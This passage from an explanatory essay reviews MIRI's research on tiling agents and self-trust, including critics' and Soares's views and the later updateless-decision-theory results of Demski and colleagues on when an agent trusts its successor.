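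The paper on HOL was the main exception. It impressed both the outside reviewer and an internal one, although Soares, by then MIRI's director, had predicted only a 10% chance of a good outside review. The internal reviewers still doubted that the obstacle mattered. One thought it probably wouldn't arise for an AI that reasons with probabilities and judges its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Another expected AI to rely mostly on heuristics, and thought that even an AI built around proofs would have easier ways to avoid the obstacle, such as a tower with very many levels.

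Reviewers liked *Inductive Coherence* less. An outside reviewer who had glanced at a few other MIRI papers described their authors as smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities". An internal reviewer objected more specifically that a system sure to reason well eventually isn't necessarily safe, because in the meantime it might be certain of something false and act on it. In the reviewer's view, a system that misses a pattern may be perfectly safe if it knows that it's unsure. The reviewer preferred research like the work that found and corrected a flaw in Q-learning, a common training method that makes systems too optimistic about their prospects.

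In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with much of this. He thought that people most likely wouldn't be able to prove strong claims about the AI they build, and that a well-founded way of reasoning with probabilities wouldn't run into similar trouble, since people more or less trust themselves. MIRI wanted to turn such intuitions into mathematics. It used logic because logic was the best tool available for statements like "this program outputs 7", not because anyone there planned to build an AI out of theorem provers.

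Soares replied to the point about heuristics that a heuristic probably won't work very well if it approximates something that wouldn't work. Of the easier solutions, he said that MIRI had tried a modular approach and found that it didn't help, and that a tall tower treats a symptom without explaining the underlying problem. He attributed most of the disagreement to two other questions: how hard it is to make advanced AI safe without understanding how it reasons, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI people build first.

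Soares's reply about heuristics is reasonable in principle, but he gave no example of a practical system that the obstacle had affected. His second question now has a fairly clear answer. The advisers had strongly agreed that the research would be least useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading systems are neural networks that already do much of the work of programmers and mathematicians, and MIRI's research did not steer developers towards anything else.

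In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy thought there was now a better case than before that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable, though its advisers were still sceptical on balance.

A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post where Yudkowsky announced the draft on tiling agents, had offered a more modest defence. The commenter conceded that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that the Löb problem would bring Friendly AI closer, since whoever builds the AI might solve it along the way, but thought people learn more from a problem where they can check whether a proof works than from one they can only argue about. By that standard the research did well, because it produced correct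 theorems and uncovered the procrastination paradox, which few people would have guessed from the informal discussion.

### Where the work stands

MIRI gradually moved away from the subject. It added a second agenda on machine learning in 2016 and later kept most of its research private for fear it might be dangerous. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* thought this policy was a poor way to attract donations from the public. By 2024 MIRI had turned mainly to policy and public communication, and its researchers on the theory of agents left to continue that work elsewhere.

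*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, had meanwhile presented the obstacle as one of several problems that arise because an agent in the real world is part of that world and much smaller than it. Such an agent can't hold a complete model of its surroundings, let alone of a successor more intelligent than itself. Demski and Garrabrant treat an agent's trust in its successor and people's trust in an AI they build as cases of delegation. They mostly describe the problems and don't claim to solve them.

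In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski returned to tiling with Hsia and Rapoport. Instead of using proofs, they consider agents that maximize expected utility. One version of an agent trusts another if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify the other version. The definition also covers people's trust in an AI, and an AI's willingness to let people make their own decisions, including the decision to switch it off.

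Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Suppose a being that predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks a person for 10 dollars, and on tails it gives them 100 dollars if they would have paid on heads. Once the coin has come up heads, paying only loses money, and the most popular decision theories advise against it. But before the toss anyone would want to be the sort of person who pays, so an agent that follows one of those theories would have a reason to modify itself. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays and doesn't have this reason to modify itself.

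In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. It's easy to prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. But the agent hardly has to trust its later versions, because they have nothing left to decide.

The more interesting theorem is about an agent that decides on each response separately, without knowing what it will do in other situations. Roughly, the argument goes like this:

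1. Forcing a later version to respond in a certain way is worth as much as having that version choose the same response freely.
2. No response is worth more than the best one.
3. The agent expects a later version that picks whatever it calculates to be best to do at least as well as the best response the agent could name now.
4. The agent knows that the later version will choose in this way.
5. So the agent has nothing to gain by forcing the response.

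The agent never has to work out what the later version will do, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle. But it needs some strong assumptions, one of which is that the agent's separate decisions are coordinated. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between, and gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now, even though it would do better to rewrite itself to always press green. The theorem excludes such cases. It also covers only self-modifications that change a single response.

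Demski and colleagues criticize step 3 most. The agent doesn't need to know which action its later version will take, but it must already know or overestimate how good that action will be. They compare this to knowing how strong your next chess move is before you have found it. A more realistic agent would be unsure because it hasn't had time to do the calculation. They use logical induction as a starting point for describing this uncertainty.

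The two theories don't yet fit together. An updateless agent acts on commitments it would have made at the beginning, but at the beginning a logical inductor has done almost no computation, so its probabilities can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want an agent that normally uses what it has learned since then and ignores it only for a good reason. If the being with the coin let people watch some practice tosses first, and took these into account in its prediction, then a sensible agent would use them to estimate the coin's bias and pay unless the chance of heads was above 10/11. It's much less clear how to do this for an agent that learns something just by thinking, because there is no separate event to count as the observation. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of updateless decision theory for such agents, but it wasn't very good and didn't lead to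 a tiling theorem.

Demski and colleagues call their theorems mathematical sketches and expect even the next ones to be "woefully unrealistic". The theorems are about agents with an explicit utility function and explicit probabilities for their own future decisions, but a trained neural network may have neither.
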